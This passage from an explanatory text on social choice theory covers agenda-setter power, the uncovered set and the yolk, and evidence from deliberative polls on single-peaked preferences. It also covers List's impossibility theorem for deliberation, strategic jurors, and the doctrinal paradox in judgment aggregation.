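| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

Majorities prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x. If voters are sincere, the agenda setter can start from z and propose y, then x, then w, and every proposal passes. The group ends up with w, her favourite, even though all three voters prefer z to w.

Now suppose she announces the same agenda in advance and the voters are strategic. They can see that x would lose to w in the last vote, so accepting x in the second vote means getting w. A majority prefers y to w, so it rejects x and keeps y. The setter can do better by announcing x followed by y. If x fails, y will beat z in the second vote, and if x passes, it will beat y. The first vote is therefore a choice between x and y, and x wins. But no agenda that she fixes in advance gets her w.

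This is because z covers w, since z beats w and also beats x, the only policy that w beats. Feld and colleagues report Shepsle and Weingast's 1984 proof that, with strategic voters and an agenda fixed in advance, a setter cannot get an outcome that the status quo covers. The outcome must beat the status quo or beat something that beats it. Strategic voting therefore limits the setter to a chain of at most two steps, whereas sincere voting allows a chain of any length.

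The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers. In this example it contains x, y and z. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the set, because it covers every other option.

The uncovered set can also rule out some outcomes when a group divides a budget, even though every division loses to some other. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2003), in *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems*, found that it sometimes leaves only a few possible divisions.

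### The yolk

Feld and colleagues argue that majority rule restricts an agenda setter even when voters vote sincerely. Their argument uses the yolk, the smallest circle (or ball, with three issues) that touches or crosses every median line. Its centre is a kind of middle of the legislature, and its radius, r, measures how far the legislature is from having a policy that no rival can beat. If r is zero, all the median lines meet at one point, which is the Condorcet winner.

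A policy can never beat another that is more than 2r closer to the centre of the yolk. The line halfway between the two policies, at right angles to the line joining them, divides the members, who each vote for the policy on their side. The side containing the parallel median line has the majority, and every median line passes within r of the centre. The policy further from the centre can therefore win only if the halfway line is also within r of the centre, which means that policy is at most 2r further from the centre than its rival.

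From this, Feld and colleagues derive limits for a setter who starts with a status quo at distance d from the centre:

| Procedure | Greatest possible distance of the outcome from the centre |
|---|---|
| One vote | d + 2r |
| A series of k votes, with sincere voters | d + 2kr |
| Agenda fixed in advance, with strategic voters | d + 4r |
| Status quo voted on last | d + 2r |

The last limit applies because the outcome must beat the status quo in a direct vote, however many other votes come first. The setter can then do no better than make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

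For the three legislators choosing between roads and schools, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle of their ideal points, with its centre at about (3.3, 2.7) and a radius of about 1.02. The status quo of (3, 3) is 0.4 units from the centre, so a setter who wants a policy 20 units from the centre needs at least ten votes, even if everyone votes sincerely. She would also have to move the policy back and forth across the space in ever larger jumps.

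If new proposals can't differ much from the current policy, moving policy away from the centre becomes very slow. Feld and colleagues calculate how slow for a yolk with a radius of 1 and a rule that no proposal may be more than 6 units from the current policy. One vote can move policy from a distance of 2 from the centre to a distance of 4, but from 10 to only 10.58, and from 30 to only 30.20. Moving inwards is much easier. Without a limit on the size of each step, the setter can reach any policy closer to the centre than the current one in at most two votes.

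How much these limits matter depends on the size of the yolk. Feld and colleagues expect it to be small compared with the spread of members' ideal points, and probably to shrink as the number of members grows. If so, the three-person examples common in this field, including those here, exaggerate what a setter can do in a large parliament.

### A setter who adapts her proposals

The limit that strategic voters place on the setter depends on her fixing the agenda in advance. Ali and colleagues study a setter who decides what to propose next after she sees the result of each vote. She can't make binding promises about later proposals, and the voters look ahead. In each of a known number of rounds, she puts one proposal against the policy then in force, and the winner of the last round becomes law.

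In the four-policy example, this setter can get w in three rounds. The table gives the final outcome for each policy in force and each number of rounds left:

| Policy in force | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

In the last round, the proposer offers the policy she likes best among those that would pass. If z is in force, that policy is y.

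Suppose two rounds are left, z is in force and the agenda setter proposes y. If the voters reject y, she will propose it again in the last round and it will pass. If they accept it now, she will replace it with x in the last round. A majority prefers x to y, so the voters accept y.

With three rounds left, accepting y leads to w and rejecting it leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they accept y. The same two voters support the agenda setter in the next two rounds, and w becomes law.

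Voters 1 and 3 would both be better off if they kept z, but neither can rely on the other to do so. If z survived until the last round, voter 3 would join voter 2 in replacing it with y, which voter 1 likes least.

This result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability: for every policy except the setter's favourite, there must be another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. They prove that if there are finitely many policies and nobody is indifferent between any two, a setter with enough rounds gets her favourite from every starting point if and only if the condition holds. When it does, n − 1 rounds are always enough for n policies.

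The condition fails if, for example, majorities prefer x to both w and z, w to y, and y to z. The setter would like to replace x with w, but no majority would agree. In the last round she would replace z with x, so voters who know this have no reason to accept w earlier. She would be better off without the freedom to adapt her proposals. If she could bind herself to propose w and then y, she would get w, because rejecting w would lead to y, which a majority likes less.

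*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, proves that the condition almost always holds in McKelvey's model when there are three or more issues. With two issues, it fails whenever the setter's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. A setter who wanted to spend 10 million on roads could not count on getting her way with A, B and C, but she could improve her position by adding a third issue to the bill, even one on which the status quo already suits her.

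The condition also holds whenever the setter can combine a policy with payments. Suppose a chair who doesn't vote has nothing, and three members have 34, 33 and 33 units. In each of three rounds she takes everything from the member who has the most, or from one of them if there is a tie:

| | Chair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| After round 1 | 34 | 0 | 33 | 33 |
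| After round 2 | 67 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Members 1 and 3 know they would end up with nothing even if they rejected the first proposal, because two rounds are enough to reduce them both to zero. If they vote yes when indifferent, the chair gets everything. The proof also covers other ways of breaking ties, as long as each member always breaks the same tie in the same way. Three rounds are enough for any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. Stricter rules may take more rounds, but never more than the number of voters, unless some member has a veto.

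### How far the setter's power extends

The setter needs a deadline to get her way. Suppose that in the four-policy example she can keep revising the policy until she chooses to stop or a proposal fails. Once y is in force, the voters will not accept x, because they know she would then replace it with w, which a majority likes less than y. Starting from z, she therefore gets only y, her third choice. Ali and colleagues prove that a setter does at least as well with several rounds as with one, and at least as well with one as with no limit. She may thus have a reason to create a deadline by manufacturing a crisis or attaching her proposal to something urgent, such as raising the government's debt limit.

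The yolk still limits a setter who adapts her proposals. Each policy in her sequence must beat the one before, so each round can move the outcome at most 2r further from the yolk's centre. If r is 0.1 and she wants a policy 20 units further out than the status quo, she needs at least 100 rounds. Few legislatures vote on the same question that often before a deadline.

Voting on the status quo last is a weaker safeguard than it looks because, as Ali and colleagues point out, a legislature may consider several bills on the same subject before the policy takes effect. Each bill then has to beat the law that the previous one created, not the original status quo, so the setter can still lead members through a chain of policies.

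Some evidence suggests that procedural power matters in practice. Ali and colleagues cite Berry and Fowler, who found that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence over policy, and Fouirnaies, who found that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with procedural authority. But this influence is far weaker than a dictator's. Real agenda setters don't know exactly what everyone wants, other members can often make proposals, and a majority can sometimes remove a leader who abuses the position.

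### Evidence from real rankings

Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, measured how often a setter could change the winner just by changing the order of the votes. They used PrefLib, a public collection of preference rankings from real people, and analysed 136 sets of rankings that each had an odd number of voters. For each set, they calculated what share of the losing options would win under some order if everyone voted sincerely. The averages were as follows:

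| | Up to four options | Five or more options |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment procedure | 0% | 3.4% |
| Successive procedure | 15.7% | 9.9% |

The zero means that all 108 sets with three or four options had a Condorcet winner, which wins under the amendment procedure whatever the order. Under the successive procedure, a Condorcet winner can lose if members vote on it too early, as the £60,000 museum grant did when it came first, so the setter has more opportunities to influence the result.

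When setters fail, it is rarely because the right order is too hard to find. Bredereck and colleagues give quick methods for finding such an order, if one exists, under both procedures. Under the successive procedure, for example, the setter puts her favourite last and works backwards, each time adding an option that fewer than half the voters rank above everything already on the list. Each of these options fails when its turn comes, so her favourite wins.

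They also asked how large a bloc of extra voters would have to join the electorate to make a losing option win. On average, the bloc had to be about 40 to 46 per cent as large as the original electorate with up to eight options, and over 90 per cent as large with nine or more. The smallest bloc that could change the winner at all averaged at least 22 per cent of the original electorate. These figures suggest that a handful of extra votes would seldom be enough, but they don't measure how often existing members could gain by voting strategically.

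Studies of actual legislatures have found both sincere and strategic voting. Bredereck and colleagues cite work by Enelow and Koehler, who found strategic votes in the US House of Representatives in 1977, and by Rasch, who found that strategic voting very rarely succeeded in the Norwegian parliament.

None of the PrefLib rankings came from a parliament, and members of a party may have more similar preferences than the people in these data. A more important limitation is that the setter in this study can only reorder a fixed list of options. In the division of 100 units, member 1 succeeded by drafting new proposals that turned the other two against each other. The low success rates for reordering are therefore weak evidence about a setter who can also write the options. Letting other members make proposals would check that power more directly. If member 2 could answer (98, 1, 1) with (0, 50,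 50), member 3 would support it. The cycle could still continue, but member 1 could no longer choose where it stopped.

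## What debate before a vote does to preferences

An agenda setter can exploit a majority cycle to lead legislators from one budget to another, as long as none of them changes their mind about roads or schools. But members of a parliament debate before they vote, and if the debate changes their preferences, it might remove the cycle.

List defines deliberation as a procedure designed to promote substantive, balanced and civil discussion before a collective decision. Participants discuss the options and the reasons for them, hear a range of views and treat each other with respect. The definition doesn't require them to be truthful or unselfish, or to reach agreement.

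A group can vote without discussion, as in a postal ballot of people who never meet. It can talk until everyone agrees, without voting, as the Quakers do. Or it can discuss the options and then vote, as parliaments and most committees do. Which of these makes sense depends on what discussion does to people's preferences.

### Does debate produce agreement, or change nothing?

Very few organisations can rely on debate to produce agreement. Those that could would not need voting rules, and Arrow's theorem would not be a problem for them. Jon Elster summed up the hope for such agreement in 1986: "a rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences."

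Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues developed, show how discussion affects ordinary people's preferences. Researchers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing material. The participants, usually 130 to 350 people, then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small moderated groups and questioning experts. At the end they answer the interview questions again.

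*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) analysed nine of these polls, covering thirteen issues. It measures agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen participants have the same first choice. That probability fell on nine of the thirteen issues, and by 0.046 on average, so these debates brought people no closer to consensus.

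Gerry Mackie claims nearly the opposite, that public debate seldom seems to change anyone's mind about the question at hand. He thinks its effects are mostly delayed or hidden. Participants did change their minds at these weekend polls, though he may be right about debates people follow from a distance. At a poll for the Texas electricity company SWEPCO, the number of participants whose first choice was wind or solar power fell from 103 to 65, while the number who chose energy conservation rose from 25 to 115. The Condorcet winner changed on eight of the thirteen issues.

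Debate can change minds in several ways. Someone who prefers coal to nuclear power may switch after learning how much coal pollutes, without caring any more about clean air. Someone else may notice that two of their opinions conflict, or start to consider people they had never thought about.

But changing people's minds doesn't necessarily help with cycles. The political theorist David van Mill pointed out that open debate can leave a group with preferences that are just as hard to aggregate as before. Debate may also move everyone in the same direction without changing who disagrees with whom. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect this by comparing the order of participants' opinions before and after debate, and applies it to two online deliberative polls with 7,871 participants across 32 countries. The order stays the same if everyone moves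 the same distance towards one end of the scale, but changes if debate reshuffles who agrees with whom.

### Single-peaked preferences and the median voter

A group can avoid cycles without agreeing on the best option if its disagreement has the right structure. Suppose three councillors have to choose a speed limit for the town centre, in kilometres per hour:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
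|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Councillor 2 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Councillor 3 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

These preferences are single-peaked. With the five limits in numerical order, each councillor likes the limits less and less moving away from their favourite in either direction. The condition only restricts comparisons between limits on the same side of the favourite, so Councillor 2 must prefer 20 to 10 but could have preferred 20 to 40. A councillor with the ranking 10, 20, 50, 40, 30, who wants either quiet streets or fast traffic and nothing in between, would not have single-peaked preferences.

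The condition is demanding because everyone's ranking has to fit the same line. A single person's ranking always fits some line, because the options can go in that person's order of preference.

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. In the example this is 30. Everyone whose favourite is 30 or lower prefers 30 to any higher limit, such as 40, because they like a limit less the further it rises above their favourite. These voters are a majority because 30 is the median. By the same reasoning, a majority prefers 30 to any lower limit, so 30 beats every alternative.

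Single-peaked preferences also rule out cycles. If the council drops some of the limits, preferences over the rest are still single-peaked, so one of the remaining limits is a Condorcet winner. Three limits therefore can't form a cycle, because each would lose to another and none could be the winner. When there are no ties, a longer cycle always contains a cycle of three, so longer cycles are impossible too.

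The rankings in Condorcet's example of a cycle, xyz, yzx and zxy, cannot all be single-peaked on the same line. With three options on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. Here each option comes last for somebody, so none of them can go in the middle.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

David Miller in 1992, and John Dryzek and Christian List in 2003, argued that debate can make preferences single-peaked, because people who cannot agree on an answer may still come to agree on what the dispute is about. List calls this meta-agreement.

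List and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between coal, natural gas and wind power. The participants first realise that the main question is how to trade off cost against the environment. They then learn enough to order the options from coal, which is the cheapest and dirtiest, through gas to wind, which is the cleanest and most expensive. Each participant then decides how much weight to give cost and the environment, picks a favourite, and ranks the other options by how far they lie from it in that order. An environmentalist would rank wind first, then gas, then coal, and someone worried about bills might rank them the other way round. Nobody would rank gas last, so majority preferences could not form a cycle.

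People could also develop single-peaked preferences without thinking much. If politicians' rankings already fit a line, voters who copy the politicians they support will have rankings that fit it too. The outcome of the vote would be just as coherent, but there would be less reason to credit the debate for it.

Riker accepted that a shared view of the political dimension would guarantee a transitive result. He expected this to happen only on minor issues.

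### What the polls found

A single unusual ranking can keep a large group's preferences from being single-peaked, so List and colleagues measured how close each group came. They ordered the options along the line that fit the most participants' rankings and calculated S = m/n, where m is the number of participants whose rankings fit that line and n is the total number of participants. In Condorcet's three-voter cycle, any two rankings fit a common line but all three do not, so S is 2/3. In their computer simulations with 101 voters and three options, a Condorcet winner was more likely to exist when S was higher.

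Across the thirteen issues, S rose by 0.101 on average, or about ten percentage points. The increase depended on how much public attention the issue had received beforehand:

| Attention before the poll | Issues | Fitting one line before | Fitting one line after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: electricity policies in Texas, sharing tax revenue in New Haven | 7 | 48.6% | 62.7% | +14.1 |
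| Moderate: goals of electricity policy in Texas | 3 | 30.8% | 42.4% | +11.6 |
| High: Australian republic, British monarchy, New Haven airport | 3 | 75.1% | 74.5% | −0.6 |

The rows are not fully comparable, because the minimum value of S depends on the number of options. If nobody is indifferent, the minimum is 67 per cent with three options, 33 per cent with four and 13 per cent with five. The pattern remains after a rough adjustment for this difference.

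The largest increase, from 51.5 to 80.3 per cent, was on whether the towns around New Haven should share their property taxes. The options had an obvious order, from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to compulsory sharing, and this order fitted more participants' preferences than any other.

The increase was also larger among participants who were better informed at the end. On the ten issues with enough factual questions to test this, S rose by 14.7 points among the better informed and by 5.2 among the rest. On the three issues with the most public attention, it rose by 8.1 points among the better informed and fell by 10.6 among the rest. This counts against the idea that participants were only copying politicians, though people who answer more of the factual questions correctly may also differ in other ways.

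An experiment within the New Haven poll gives better evidence that discussion was the cause. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first. In each group, all or most of the increase on taxes came during the part of the weekend when it discussed taxes.

These results do not show that debate prevents cycles. All thirteen groups had a Condorcet winner both before and after the debate, so there was no cycle at the top for debate to remove. This was true even on a question about electricity goals, where only 24 per cent of the participants fitted a common line at the start. Nine of the thirteen issues concerned electricity in Texas, so the polls cover fewer subjects than the number suggests.

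A good fit also doesn't prove that participants had the line in mind. At the SWEPCO poll, the best-fitting line put fossil fuels next to wind and solar power, followed by conservation and then buying electricity from elsewhere. No obvious consideration would put them in that order.

The polls give the least reason to expect debate to help on the issues that parliaments find hardest. When an issue had already received a lot of attention, a weekend of discussion among ordinary citizens made no difference on average. Leaving the European Union was such an issue for the House of Commons. Before the votes of 2019, its members had argued about it for years, and many had told their voters where they stood.

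### Disputes that do not fit on one line

Jonathan Aldred objected in 2004 that many issues have more than one dimension. The three legislators' majorities could cycle, for example, because their budgets varied along two dimensions, roads and schools. Debate could even make cycles more likely if a group that thought it was arguing only about cost discovered that fairness was also at stake.

A group can also avoid cycles under conditions weaker than single-peakedness. Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that it is enough for every set of three options to include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks last. Suppose a town is choosing between a casino, a swimming pool and a library, and everyone ranks the casino either first or last. Within each of these two groups, some people prefer the pool to the library and some prefer the library. Each option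 then comes last for somebody, so the preferences are not single-peaked. But with an odd number of voters, the casino either beats both alternatives or loses to both, so there is no cycle.

This helps only if people's preferences have such a pattern. Talking about cost and pollution could plausibly lead people to put energy sources in order, but it is less clear why debate would stop people from ranking the casino second.

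Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello criticised the three steps themselves. According to the summary in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025), they argue that participants must understand the shared dimension in the same way and agree on where each option falls on it. The dimension must also set two considerations against each other, and the reasons for favouring one must exclude the reasons for favouring the other. Otherwise people can accept both sets of reasons and judge options by how well they balance the two, which adds a further dimension. For example, someone who cares about both cost and pollution might decide that gas is neither cheap enough nor clean enough, and rank it below both coal and wind.

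This is a strong objection to the claim that debate produces perfectly single-peaked preferences, but a weaker one to the claim that debate moves a group closer to them. In New Haven, the group's preferences were much closer to single-peaked at the end, although nearly a fifth of the participants still did not fit the line.

### Like-minded groups

Discussion sometimes makes groups more extreme, an effect known as group polarisation. A mildly conservative group may become strongly conservative after its members talk, and a mildly progressive group strongly progressive. Christian List replies that researchers have observed this mainly in groups whose members already agree, whereas deliberative polls mix people with different views.

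He also points out, correctly, that preferences can be both polarised and single-peaked, but this makes the median less attractive. If 26 of 51 residents want a speed limit of 10 and the other 25 want 50, their preferences may be single-peaked. The Condorcet winner is then 10, which is the last choice of nearly half the town and not a compromise.

Mixed groups are less likely to polarise than like-minded ones, but discussion in them may also change the result less. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) compares the two kinds of group in Kultur Komitee, a Swiss programme in which participants chose projects to fund. Of the 17 projects that the groups selected, 7 would also have won on the participants' individual online votes. Discussion in like-minded groups added another 7 and discussion in mixed groups only 3, possibly because people in the mixed groups found it hard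 to agree and settled the matter by voting among themselves.

### Simulated debates

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, found that debate can create cycles as well as remove them. They simulated groups whose members start with random rankings of three options and take turns announcing them. After each announcement, the others may move towards the announced ranking. How far they move depends on how much weight they give their own opinion.

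One version of the model measures the distance between two rankings by counting 2 for each pair of options that they put in opposite orders, and 1 for each pair that only one of them treats as a tie. After an announcement, a listener adopts the ranking with the smallest value of

w × (distance from own ranking)² + (1 − w) × (distance from announced ranking)²,

where w is the weight the listener gives their own opinion.

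Suppose someone with the ranking yxz hears xyz and chooses the response with the lowest score. If w is 0.5, keeping yxz and adopting xyz both score 2, while treating x and y as tied scores 1, so the listener moves halfway. If w is 0.9, keeping yxz scores 0.4 and the tie scores 1, so the listener doesn't move. But if this stubborn listener hears the exact opposite of their own ranking, keeping it scores 3.6 and moving one step towards the speaker scores 3.4, so the listener moves one step. Stubborn people in this model therefore ignore opinions close to their own but make small concessions to distant ones.

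Rafiee Rad and Roy found that debate tends to create irrational group preferences when members are strongly biased towards their own opinions. Otherwise, it tends to bring members' preferences closer to a slightly looser form of single-peakedness, in which a person can have several tied favourites next to each other on the line.

The simulation's members exchange rankings but never give reasons, so it shows a risk of debate without predicting how real debates will turn out. As Sahrani observes, the members have no idea what the issue is about, so they cannot reach the kind of meta-agreement that Miller, Dryzek and List had in mind. In Sahrani's own model, people also exchange beliefs about where each candidate stands on several policies, and debate does reduce cycles. He calibrated the model on data from America in One Room, a deliberative experiment, and it fitted the changes in opinion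 better when people's influence depended on their ego than when it depended on their knowledge.

The outcome of simulated debates also depends heavily on who speaks first. In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy used the same kind of model and gave some members more influence over the others. In groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's original ranking was the closest to the group's final ranking, or tied for closest, in 35 to 37 per cent of simulations. For members who neither spoke first nor had the most influence, the figure was about 8 per cent. Having the most influence mattered more than speaking first in groups of three, but this advantage quickly disappeared as groups grew.

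The first speaker's advantage can give a chair power similar to an agenda setter's, because a chair who cannot choose the order of the votes may still be able to choose the order of the speakers. Rafiee Rad and colleagues found that this advantage tends to be larger when preferences become more orderly. A group whose rankings are more orderly after a debate may therefore have learned what the issue is about, or may just have followed whoever spoke first. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (2026) assumes a similar effect in its model, where participants bargain in pairs and each pair's stated views move towards the result of the previous round.

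Juan Perote-Peña and Ashley Piggins model debate when one ranking of the options is objectively correct. In their model, people who rank two options correctly never change that view, but they can persuade only those whose rankings are close enough to their own. If people listen only to those who almost agree with them, nobody changes their mind. If they are more open, the group can find the correct ranking, but only with a suitable voting rule and a careful choice of who talks to whom and in what order.

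### List's theorem on changing preferences

List proved in 2011 that debate faces an impossibility result of its own. He treats a debate as a function that takes everyone's ranking beforehand and gives everyone's ranking afterwards. List sets out five conditions that one might want it to meet:

- Universal domain: members can start with any rankings.
- Rationality: every member ends with a complete and transitive ranking.
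- Consensus preservation: if everyone has the same ranking at the start, they all keep it.
- Minimal relevance: no member's final ranking always ignores that member's own starting ranking.
- Pairwise independence: the members' final preferences between x and y depend only on their starting preferences between x and y.

With three or more options, only one function meets all five, and under that function nobody ever changes their mind.

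With two options, everyone could adopt the majority's preference after debate. With three, doing so can leave every member with cyclical preferences, as in Condorcet's cycle. If everyone adopted the chair's ranking instead, the other members' initial rankings would have no effect on anyone's final ranking. If everyone adopted the ranking by Borda score, their final preference between x and y could depend on how members initially ranked z.

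A debate that made any set of rankings single-peaked would have to change some of them, and so break one of these conditions. Pairwise independence is the natural one to give up. People discover that coal, gas and wind can be ordered along a line by thinking about all three, and what they learn about coal may well change how they compare gas with wind. But without pairwise independence, someone could manipulate the debate by misstating their own view of coal to shift how others compare gas with wind.

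The theorem also assumes that people's initial rankings alone determine their final ones. In a real debate, the final rankings also depend on the evidence and reasons people offer. Taking these into account does not automatically avoid the problem, since List proved a similar result for judgments about whether propositions are true.

### When jurors have a reason to lie

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that jurors can still have reason to vote against their own evidence when unanimity is required. List gives an example with twelve jurors who must be unanimous to convict. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each juror has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time. Each juror wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is above 99 per cent. If they all vote according to their own evidence, they convict an innocent defendant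 with probability 0.3¹², less than one in a million.

Suppose eleven jurors vote honestly and the twelfth has evidence that points to innocence. The twelfth juror's vote matters only when the other eleven all vote guilty. In that case, eleven pieces of evidence point to guilt and one to innocence, so the odds of guilt are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, and the twelfth juror should vote guilty. The others can reason in the same way, so the jurors can't all be expected to vote honestly, and a unanimity rule meant to protect the innocent may fail to do so.

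Discussion solves this problem when jurors have the same standard of proof. If they share their evidence before the vote, they should convict when at least nine of the twelve pieces point to guilt. With nine, the odds of guilt are about 161 to 1. With eight, they are about 30 to 1, which is too low to meet the jurors' standard. Nobody gains by lying, because everyone wants the same verdict once they know the facts.

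Jurors who need different amounts of evidence to convict may lie to one another when they deliberate. David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen describe three jurors, each with one piece of evidence, who must be unanimous to convict. Two of them would convict only if all three pieces pointed to guilt, while the third would convict if even one did. The third juror's report matters only if the other two both have evidence of guilt. In that case the third juror wants a conviction, and so claims to have evidence of guilt even without it. The other two know this, so they have no reason to believe the claim.

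The voting rule affects how honest the debate is. When jurors are unsure of one another's standards of proof, telling the truth is sometimes their best strategy under majority rule, but they still have a reason to mislead each other if the verdict must be unanimous. Members of a parliament usually know one another's aims, which makes unsupported claims harder to believe. Their debates are likely to change more minds when speakers produce evidence their opponents can check.

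## Votes on reasons and the consistency of a group's judgments

Some bodies must decide which of the reasons raised in debate they accept. A court must explain its verdict, and a promotions committee must show that it applied its criteria. Such bodies answer several connected questions, and the majority's answers can contradict one another even when each member's own answers are consistent.

Judgment aggregation combines individual judgments on logically connected propositions into group judgments. Judgments here have no degrees, so a member either accepts a proposition or does not.

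### The doctrinal paradox

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in 1986. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant breached it (q), so finding the defendant liable means accepting "p and q".

| | p: valid contract | q: breach | p and q: liable |
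|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 2–1 |

Judges 1 and 2 are the majority for p, and judges 1 and 3 are the majority for q, so only judge 1 is in both. The court can find the defendant liable against the view of two judges, or it can dismiss the case after accepting everything the law requires for liability.

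Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit named the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that reasons together. A legislature can face it over a budget. Suppose three parties of equal size hold the following views, and any new spending has to come from new taxes or a larger deficit:

| | Raise spending | Refuse new taxes | Forbid a larger deficit |
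|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Party 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Party 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Party 1 would borrow, Party 2 would tax, and Party 3 would leave spending alone. Each party has a workable budget, but the three majority decisions cannot all be carried out.

The votes may also be months apart. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September it must decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and its earlier promises limit what it can consistently say.

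Two majorities always share at least one member, so consistent members can't produce majorities for two contradictory propositions. Three majorities may have no member in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority votes can produce an inconsistency exactly when the list of propositions includes three or more that cannot all be true together, but where dropping any one would allow the rest to be. The three budget decisions are such a set. So are "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "z is better than x", which makes Condorcet's majority cycle an instance of the same problem.

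In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List estimates how often voting on two premises, p and q, would give a different result from voting directly on the conclusion "p and q". If each member is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on the premises, only about a quarter of a large group accepts both, so a direct vote rejects the conclusion. But each premise wins its own majority in 25 per cent of cases, and in those cases the two results differ. On a similar assumption, majority cycles over three options occur in about 9 per cent of cases.

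How often the dilemma arises depends heavily on how members form their views, which in practice they don't do at random. If each member independently has a 0.6 probability of accepting each premise, only about 36 per cent will accept both, and a large group will almost certainly face the dilemma. If most members are likely to reject one of the premises, the dilemma will almost never arise.

### List and Pettit's theorem

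List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of two or more people who have to judge p, q, "p and q" and its negation. No rule for combining their judgments meets all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of individual judgments, as long as each member's judgments are rational in the sense defined next.
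- Collective rationality: the group accepts every proposition or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows logically from what it has accepted.
- Anonymity: the rule treats all members equally, as in May's theorem.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The example of the three judges shows why. Two of them accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q". Anonymity requires that only the number of supporters matter, and systematicity requires that the same number have the same effect for every proposition. The court must therefore accept all three propositions or none. It can't accept all three, because they can't all be true. If it accepts none, it must accept "p and q", since it has to accept either that or its negation. But "p and q" implies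 p, which the court has not accepted.

Adding pairs in which one judge accepts both p and q and the other rejects both extends the argument to any larger odd number of judges. A group with an even number of judges can split equally over "p and q", and the conditions then require it either to accept both that proposition and its negation or to accept neither.

In a second paper with the main title *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare their result with Arrow's theorem. Systematicity resembles Arrow's independence condition but is stronger, because independence would let a group use a different rule for each proposition. Anonymity is likewise stronger than non-dictatorship. But List and Pettit need no counterpart to the Pareto principle, so a group can't escape their theorem by ignoring unanimous opinions.

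Neither of these theorems follows directly from the other, but later work connects them. Independence and non-dictatorship can replace the two stronger conditions if the propositions have enough logical connections and the group adopts any set of judgments that all its members share. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, applying this result to propositions about which option is better yields Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties.

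Under anonymity and systematicity, a rule depends only on the vote totals, which do not show whether the members were consistent. The judges voted 2–1 for a contract, 2–1 for a breach and 2–1 against liability. The totals would be the same if two judges accepted both premises but denied liability, and the third rejected both premises but found liability. The rule must give both courts the same answer, so it is not very surprising that the answer is sometimes inconsistent.

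Some groups can keep systematicity by giving up a different condition. Majority voting on every proposition gives consistent judgments if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for each proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The majority's judgments are then the same as the median member's, which are consistent. This requirement resembles single-peakedness, except that the line orders people instead of options.

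A group can also require a larger majority. If the largest set of conflicting propositions contains three, as in the budget, a threshold of more than two thirds guarantees consistency. For the group to accept all three, fewer than a third of its members could reject each one, so at least one member would have to accept all three, which a consistent member would not do. However, many questions remain undecided under this rule, which is more tolerable for a learned society than for a legislature that has to pass a budget.

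### Voting on the premises

Under the premise-based procedure, a group takes a majority vote on each premise and infers the conclusion from the results. By this method, the court finds the defendant liable. The procedure sacrifices systematicity, because the judges' own conclusions about liability no longer count.

It also gives members a reason to lie. Judge 2 believes there was a contract but no breach, and so wants the court to find for the defendant. Judge 2 can get that result by denying that there was a contract, which defeats p by two votes to one. Judge 3 can do the same by denying the breach.

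List reports from his work with Franz Dietrich that if members care mainly about the conclusion, it is always in their interest to vote for every premise when they accept the conclusion and against every premise when they reject it. If everyone does so, the premise-based procedure always reaches the same conclusion as a direct vote. Here judges 2 and 3 would vote against both premises, and the court would record that there was neither a contract nor a breach, even though two of the three judges believed there was a contract and two believed there was a breach. The main argument for the procedure was that it gives the group's real reasons, and in this case it would fail to do so.

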